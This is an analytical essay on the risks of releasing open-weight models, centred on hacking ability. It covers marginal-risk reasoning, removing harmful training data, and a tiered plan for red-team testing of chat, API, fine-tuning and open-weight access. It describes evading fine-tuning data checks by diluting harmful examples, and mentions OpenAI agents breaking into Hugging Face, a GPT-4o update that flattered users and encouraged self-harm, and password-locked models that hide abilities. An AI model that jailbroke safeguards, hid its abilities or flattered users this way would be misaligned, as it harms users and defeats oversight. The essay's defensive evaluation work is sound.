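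Z.ai's timed test suggests that GLM-5.3 also gains less from extra time than Mythos 5 does. Tripling the time limit from two hours to six raised GLM-5.3's total of completed attack-building tasks from 105 to 130, and Mythos 5's from 181 to 247. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage simulated attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

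Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones agree fairly well when expressed in months. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, and it later put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best US models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis from the research group Epoch AI, puts the gap for GLM-5.3 at six to seven months. The lead held by closed models therefore gives defenders only part of a year.

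### Should a release get credit for what already exists?

The Inkling decision relied mainly on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. This makes sense for one developer at one moment, because withholding a model protects nobody if criminals can already download another that is equally capable and just as easy to use.

The trouble is that every release joins the baseline for the next one. Let $B_t$ be the score of the best open-weight model on some dangerous task and $c_t$ the score of a new model. The new model's marginal contribution is

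$$m_t = \max(0,\; c_t - B_t)$$

and once it is out, the baseline becomes $B_{t+1} = B_t + m_t$. After $T$ releases,

$$B_T - B_0 = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} m_t$$

If developers accept any release that raises the baseline by four points or less, ten releases can raise it by 40. OpenAI found that gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capabilities, which is a real example of a small, acceptable increase.

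*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's own results on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. K3, from July, solved 33.3% of the tasks, and K3.1 Pro solved 81%, an increase of almost 48 percentage points. But by October another open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, had scored 85.7%, so K3.1 Pro adds nothing over that baseline. Whether releasing a model appears to add a large risk or none can therefore depend on whether a competitor has already released a similarly capable one.

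Defenders of marginal risk are right about Moonshot's own choice. If Moonshot had kept K3.1 Pro to itself, anyone could still have downloaded V4.1-Flash, so the only effect would have been to deny people a useful model. But their argument doesn't hold for a government, or for a group of developers who could agree on a limit, because they can influence the baseline as well as the next release. If every company justifies its release by pointing to the others' models, each decision may be reasonable while the combined result is one that none of them would have chosen.

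An absolute limit, such as OpenAI's "High" level, avoids this problem because it doesn't move when a competitor releases something. But it can block a model that would add nothing to what people already have. OpenAI used both kinds of comparison for gpt-oss, which seems better than relying on either alone.

People can also disagree about whether the baseline should include jailbroken hosted models. They are existing tools too, and including them makes almost any open release look less risky. But a provider can fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A developer who justifies an open release by pointing to a weakness in someone else's hosted model may lose that justification within weeks, while the weights stay available.

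The strongest evidence on marginal risk would be a record of the harm that open models have caused. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after the release of its weights. Lambert argued that this weakened the case for banning open models.

It does count against predictions of immediate disaster. But attackers who run a model privately leave no records with a provider, so investigators may not be able to tell which model they used, and a month is a short time. Later in October, a run of critical vulnerability disclosures was nicknamed "Black October". Lambert (2026) returned to the question on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, and took reports of overstretched incident responders as a sign that people were working to patch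 the internet, which "seems like the system working". A wave of disclosures can't settle the dispute over open weights, because it doesn't show which models found the flaws or whether criminals exploited them first.

### Can a developer remove the ability itself?

If users can remove a model's refusals once its weights are public, a developer can try to release a model that lacks the knowledge needed for the harmful task. According to Constantin, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training so that the open release wouldn't advance what freely available models can do. A version trained without those cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's exploit test, compared with 81% for the public version.

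The drop may be even less impressive than it looks. All four percentages reported from this test are what a set of 21 tasks would give, with 7, 17, 18 and 19 solved. If the test is that small, the cuts cost the model two tasks, which could easily be chance. They would also have moved it from one task ahead of V4.1-Flash to one task behind. (A larger test with a multiple of 21 tasks would fit the percentages too.)

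The comparison with K3 is more telling, because even with the cuts, K3.1 Pro solved well over twice as many tasks. In the announcement on its Kimi website, Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training after the initial stage, covering coding and hundreds of other areas. Writing an exploit takes much of the same skill as other difficult programming, so training a model to program better will probably make it better at hacking, even without any training in hacking. The cuts also can't have removed anything that K3 had already learned, and K3's weights were public.

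No published test appears to have checked whether fine-tuning would restore what Moonshot removed. Such a test would be unusually informative because the version trained without the cuts shows what full recovery would look like. A tester could train K3.1 Pro on exploit-writing exercises, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and record how much training it takes to get from 81% back to 90.5%. If a few hours are enough, the cuts protect against very little. The result might not matter much to attackers, though, since they could use V4.1-Flash instead.

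Filtering training data is more likely to work when the danger lies in specialised facts rather than general skill. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. By comparison, 16 steps or fewer usually undid the unlearning in Che and colleagues' tests.

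However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt. An attacker who has the right documents, or who connects the model to a search tool, can get around part of the protection. The models were also small, and the result may not hold for a model with hundreds of times as many parameters, which can infer more on its own. Thinking Machines Lab calls filtering training data an active research question and not yet an established solution, which still seems fair.

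Training a finished model to resist tampering has a weaker record. The most resistant model in Che and colleagues' tests was barely usable, and the defences against fine-tuning that Young reviewed mostly failed once an attacker could try many edits to the weights. So far, only filtering the data before the initial training has withstood extensive fine-tuning without obviously making the model less useful, and this has been shown only for biology. No tested defence has yet done the same for hacking.

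### What openness offers and what a release gives up

Open weights have benefits that a hosted service can't match. UK AISI notes that they give users a model that no provider can change or withdraw, and that some safety research is impossible without them, including some of the institute's own. The experiments on refusal directions and free vectors described earlier, for example, required control of a model's internals. Thinking Machines Lab adds that open weights let people inspect and revise the assumptions that a developer trained into a model. The company also argues that without strong open models, knowledge of how to train and run AI could become concentrated in a few laboratories.

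Defenders also use these models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. The DeepLearning.AI article *when guardrails go wrong* calls the same incident a clear example of open models making defence easier. Fasano and colleagues criticise the release but accept that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems.

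Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI considers Delangue's argument overstated. He told The Next Web that attackers adapt faster than defenders, and that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital can't. Delangue and Papadatos may each be right about different defenders. A technology company can use a new model the day it comes out, but a hospital with old equipment mostly depends on software makers to issue patches and then needs time to install them.

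Defenders can also get a head start without open weights. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. However, Anthropic chose who took part, and everyone outside the programme had to wait. Open weights give defenders equal access, but also give attackers access on the same day.

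Both sides of this debate have commercial interests. Lawfare cites a source close to the Trump administration who said that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Companies that publish weights also have business reasons for doing so. Their arguments may still be sound, but these interests are a good reason to rely more on tests by organizations that sell neither open-weight nor closed models.

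The strongest reason for caution is that nobody can undo a release. According to UK AISI, a developer that releases a model's weights permanently gives up the ability to detect misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses appear, control who has access, and withdraw the model. A developer that waits can still release the model later, and Thinking Machines Lab observes that a model that seems too risky today may become safer to publish once people have strengthened their defences.

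A mistaken release can't be undone, but its damage is limited because it makes a dangerous ability available only as much earlier as it would have taken someone else to publish an equivalent model. Open models go out of date quickly. K3 was far behind the best of them at exploiting software within about three months, and after that the harm that only K3 makes possible is small, even though its weights remain available. Holding a model back gains little if an equivalent would have appeared a month later, but if it would have taken a year, the delay gives software makers that year to find and fix flaws.

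By that standard, GLM-5.3 was the most doubtful of these releases. Z.ai had trained it to build attacks, it was well ahead of earlier open models at doing so, and removing its refusals took few resources. The decisions on gpt-oss and Inkling are easier to defend, since their developers tried to find the worst that fine-tuning could do and found little or nothing beyond what existing open models could do. K3.1 Pro lies in between. It appears to trail V4.1-Flash slightly, but that comparison rests on Moonshot's own test and could change if someone fine-tuned the model.

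## How should tests be matched to the access a release grants?

A developer can release a model by publishing its weights, running a chat app, letting API customers write the start of the model's reply, or offering fine-tuning on its own servers. Each option gives attackers different powers, and a good test result under one sets no upper limit on the harm possible under another that grants more access. The developer therefore needs a separate test for each kind of access it plans to offer.

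### A test for each tier

For each kind of access a release grants, testers should be able to do everything its users will be able to do, and should face the safeguards that will be running after launch. Testing a chat app with its filters off would exaggerate the risk from its users, and testing a downloadable model with filters on would understate the risk from that model.

Tests also need a safety margin, because attackers may have more time or skill than the testers. Che and colleagues take this idea from safety engineering, where designers test a structure under stress at least as extreme as they expect in use. Access isn't a single number that testers can double, as an engineer can double a building's load, but they can have extra help in finding an attack, as long as they count only attacks that the tier's users could carry out. For a chat app, they could look at log-probabilities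 and the filter's scores while searching for a prompt, then send the finished prompt through the ordinary app.

| Tier | Attacks to run | What to report | Finding that should block the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | Handwritten, automated and multi-turn jailbreaks; plain requests repeated many times | Share of requests that get harmful answers before the provider bans the account; cost of finding a universal jailbreak | A cheap, reusable jailbreak for the most dangerous subjects |
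| API with system prompt | The same, plus false claims of authorisation in the system prompt and invented earlier turns | The same, at several numbers of calls | The same, using any text the customer controls |
| API with prefill or log-probabilities | Generic openings and imitations of the model's own style; searches guided by log-probabilities | Success with and without the extra feature, with filters on | The feature gets attackers past safeguards that otherwise hold |
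| Fine-tuning API | Training on openly harmful data and on data disguised to pass the provider's checks | Share of harmful training jobs accepted; harmful answers that get past the filters; skill the tuned model keeps | A customer can train and use a model that helps with dangerous requests |
| Vetted users | Misuse by an approved customer; use of a stolen account | What the less restricted version can do; time until the provider stops the misuse | An outsider can get in, or the provider is too slow to notice serious misuse |
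| Open weights | Prefill, removal of refusals, and fine-tuning that improves the harmful skill, all without filters | Dangerous capability after the strongest attack, against a fixed limit and existing open models | Capability above the limit, after allowing for better attacks in future |

The last row uses capability because refusal rates describe only the model as its developer released it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's gpt-oss paper, calls this limitation the key flaw in earlier tests of open-weight models.

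### An invented example

Suppose a developer wants to know which access tiers it can open for a new model. The numbers in this example are invented. Before testing, the developer decides that a hosted tier fails if attackers get harmful answers to more than 10% of 200 hacking requests within a fixed budget. It also decides not to publish the weights if a fine-tuned copy can solve more than 40 of 100 hacking tasks.

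| Invented test | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Chat, filters on | 3 of 200 requests (1.5%) |
| Chat, filters on, with extra information for the testers while they search | 9 of 200 requests (4.5%) |
| Chat, filters off | 64 of 200 requests (32%) |
| Prefill, filters on | 70 of 200 requests (35%) |
| Fine-tuned weights, no filters | 198 of 200 requests (99%); 52 of 100 tasks |
| Best existing open-weight model, fine-tuned the same way | 31 of 100 tasks |

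The chat app passes, even with the margin. With 200 requests and a measured rate of 4.5%, the true rate for these attacks could be as high as about 8.4% at 95% confidence, which is still under the limit. The run without filters isn't a pass-or-fail test, but the developer can learn from it that the chat app is safe enough only while the filters work.

The model fails the prefill test at 35%, so the developer launches the chat app and leaves prefill out of the API. The 99% success rate is of little use in deciding whether to release the weights, because nearly every open-weight model reaches a similar figure. The developer keeps the weights private because the 52 tasks exceed the limit of 40 and are 21 more than anyone can get from an existing open model.

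A single pooled jailbreak rate would have led to worse decisions. Together, the chat test with the margin, the prefill test and the fine-tuning test produced 277 harmful answers to 600 requests, or 46%. That rate would have blocked the chat app, which was safe enough to launch. If the developer had sent ten times as many chat requests, with the same success rate, the pooled rate for the same model would have been 358 out of 2,400, or 15%. Neither figure includes the result the developer used to decide whether to publish the weights.

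If the fine-tuned copy had solved only 12 tasks, the developer could have published the weights as far as hacking was concerned. The prefill failure would also have mattered much less, since attackers would have gained a model that complied but was bad at hacking. It therefore makes sense to run the capability test first. If the model shows little capability, the refusal tests matter mainly for lesser harms and for people who use the model unmodified.

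### Fine-tuning APIs

The provider of a fine-tuning API still holds the weights, so it can try to stop misuse by checking the training data, testing the tuned model, and filtering the tuned model's answers.

FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, February 2025) showed how badly those defences could fail. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro through the companies' own APIs, along with an open-weight DeepSeek model, to respond to a jailbreak phrase. To get past OpenAI's and Anthropic's data checks, they mixed the harmful examples with many harmless ones. Google's API accepted the harmful examples on their own.

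Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost every request and scored at most 6% for harmfulness. Afterwards, all four scored above 80%. This score also reflects how specific and convincing an answer is, so it isn't an attack success rate. One version of the DeepSeek model scored over 93%, but it had stopped reasoning and its answers were much worse. A tester who looked only at the score would have picked that version as the most dangerous.

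Murphy and colleagues point out that a simple filter on the tuned models' answers would have stopped their attacks on the closed models, though they warn that more sophisticated attacks might get past it. Their results therefore describe services without this basic safeguard, and the same attacks could be much less effective against a service that had it. FAR.AI's fuller study, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), again found every fine-tunable model it tested vulnerable.

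Checking the training data is a weak defence by itself. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) ran a collection of attack datasets through OpenAI's moderation filter, which flagged no examples in most of them. A dataset can teach a model to comply with harmful requests without containing text that looks harmful. A provider should therefore test the tuned model before the customer can use it, and keep filtering its answers afterwards.

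OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, so the hosted fine-tuning tier now matters less for its models but more for developers like Thinking Machines Lab, which sees hosted fine-tuning as a step towards publishing weights.

### Opening the tiers in stages

In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 over fears of misuse (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). It released progressively larger versions that year, ending with the full model. Current proposals for staged release instead widen access to a single model. Thinking Machines Lab lists monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders as possible stages, and says access should widen only when the evidence supports it.

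Evidence from one stage of a release may not be relevant to the next. A developer can use a month of chat logs to learn what people try to do with the model and which jailbreaks get past its filters. That could justify giving more people chat access, but it does little to justify publishing the weights, because attackers can use those without the filters.

Hosted fine-tuning comes closer to open weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, suggest that a developer using it as a stage of release will typically not want to restrict the training data, because the developer wants to observe realistic misuse. They argue that attackers would then have little reason to disguise what they were doing.

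That may be too optimistic. The provider can still see the data and identify the account, and an attacker who expects to download the weights next month can wait. Seeing serious misuse during this stage is therefore a strong reason for the developer to stop, but seeing none is only weak evidence that the next stage is safe. Unrestricted fine-tuning could also cause harm during the trial, which is another reason to test the model's capability first.

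An option between hosted and open weights would help, but none is ready. One idea is to run part of the model on the user's computer and keep the rest on the developer's server. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part when it is small, and that nobody knows how well the approach would protect a large model. Another idea is to release an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Existing software for this can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than a large language model has.

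Stages can also be too short for anyone to learn much from them. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within 11 days of launching it as a hosted model, and the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI came out seven days after the launch. Thinking Machines Lab also points out that if stages last too long, defenders will be learning from a model that is already out of date.

Developers can reverse most of these steps, but not publishing a model's weights. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month by March 2026. Hosted access can also have permanent effects, because closing an API doesn't delete the answers customers have collected, which they can use to train an imitation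 of the model.

### The access outside testers need

Developers benefit from passing their own tests, so governments and customers also want results from outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outside testers often get only black-box API access, which lets them send inputs and read outputs, and that developers decide whether to grant even that.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than black-box access, even for a model that the public will only use through chat. A model has far too many possible inputs for auditors to test them all by sending messages. With only black-box access, they also can't test the filters separately from the model, and a developer that knows the test questions can train the model to pass them. With white-box access, auditors can also use gradients, inspect activations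 and fine-tune the model to look for abilities that don't normally appear.

Later results support only part of this. Casper and colleagues expected gradient-based attacks to be more effective, but GCG, which uses gradients, did worse than PAIR on Qwen3-4B, though an auditor with the weights can run both. The point about filters is better supported, since only a tester who can switch them off could measure how much they contribute to the robustness of a model like GPT-5.6 Sol.

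*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum an informative audit requires. Such access carries less risk than deeper access, works for any kind of model and measures how the system behaves in practice. This is compatible with the argument for deeper access. An auditor with only the weights would learn nothing about a hosted model's filters or account bans, so testing a chat app properly requires access to both the real service and a version without its safeguards.

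In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access for testers. Black-box access with minimal information might suit a minor update. For a significant jump in capability, testers would also get log-probabilities and fine-tuning. For the largest jumps, they would get full white-box access and comprehensive information about the model.

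This scheme works better for hosted models than for open ones, because it depends mainly on how much the model has improved. If a developer publishes the weights of a minor update, attackers can prefill and fine-tune it just as they could a major one. Testers should have at least the access the release will grant, however small the update.

Developers have real reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and that leaked test results could show attackers how to get past the safeguards. Testers who work for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Supervising testers also takes staff time.

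*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts the security risks into seven categories, including theft of the model, stolen credentials and accidental exposure. The report, written for the British defence think tank RUSI, draws on 39 experts and had Google's support. It matches each type of access to its risks and to specific protections, so a company worried about one risk doesn't have to refuse all access.

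Casper and colleagues' 2024 paper describes several such protections. An API can let auditors run white-box analyses without copying the weights, though designing one that is both flexible and secure remains a research problem. Auditors can also work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality contracts would bind auditors as they bind employees. Employees may pose a greater risk of leaks, since AI companies regularly recruit from each other.

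Most of these objections disappear when a company is about to publish the weights, because competitors will soon be able to study the model anyway. Even then, testers may not get the access they need. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, even though its weights were due to be published days later.

The two institutes sometimes get more access than customers do. For the comparison with K3, for example, they tested closed US models without system-level safeguards. But developers provide this access voluntarily, and the testing period can be short. UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, according to Charnock and colleagues.

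### What the rules require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring tests that match attackers' access. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, and companies may show compliance by other means. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules, including by requesting access to models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

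The Code's safety chapter, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires signatories to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in each risk scenario. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. The Code doesn't list attacks for each kind of release, but a realistic attacker can fine-tune published weights, so the natural reading is that a company publishing weights has to test fine-tuning too. Safeguards must also be robust enough for the company's "release and distribution strategy", and the Code gives fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking as examples of what they should withstand.

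Companies must leave a safety margin for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities and for safeguards that attackers disable. The Code lists wider user access as an example of a point that could trigger a new round of lighter tests. A company could apply this by testing each tier before opening it, though the Code lets companies choose their own trigger points.

Under the Code, testers should get activations, gradients, logits and the version with the fewest safeguards "as appropriate", so people can disagree about what a particular test needs. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, much longer than the 11 calendar days between K3's launch and the planned release of its weights. It also requires qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company can't find any. After launch, companies must give an adequate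 number of outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules.

US state laws leave more to the developer. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and use outside assessors, but it doesn't specify what access testers must have. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law also rely on published frameworks. These laws would be more useful if developers had to state in each framework what access testers had for every result, since readers could then compare that with the access the company sells.

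### Cost, skill and false assurance

Testing every tier is expensive because testers have to consider many methods of attack, any one of which could be enough for an attacker. Fine-tuning alone can vary in its data, length and training method, and Casper and colleagues' 2026 paper describes exhaustive tests of such attacks as computationally prohibitive. A single attack may cost only tens of dollars. According to the paper, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model as of March 2026 whose developer was known to have reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Thinking Machines Lab did the same for Inkling in July.

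A small developer may not be able to afford OpenAI's kind of study. It can save money by testing only the tiers it will open and reusing attacks from one tier in the next. If it can't afford to test a fine-tuned copy of a capable model, it can't know what it would be publishing. Cost is then a reason to start with hosted access or share the testing with a public institute.

Skill may be harder to get than computing time. In FAR.AI's leaderboard tests, an expert's attacks did far better than randomly assembled ones, so two teams with the same access and budget but different skill could reach opposite conclusions about a tier.

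A clean test result is risky to rely on. FAR.AI reported one for GPT-5.5, but UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak. A company that treats a failed attack as proof of safety may open an access tier it would otherwise have kept closed, and a standard set of tests adds to this risk if developers train their models to pass it. Reports should therefore state who attacked the model, for how long and with what access.

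Testers can also check their methods on a model with a known hidden ability. Researchers have built "password-locked" models for this purpose, which perform a task badly unless the prompt contains a secret password. If a team can't recover an ability it knows is there, its failure to find one in a new model is very weak evidence that the model has none.
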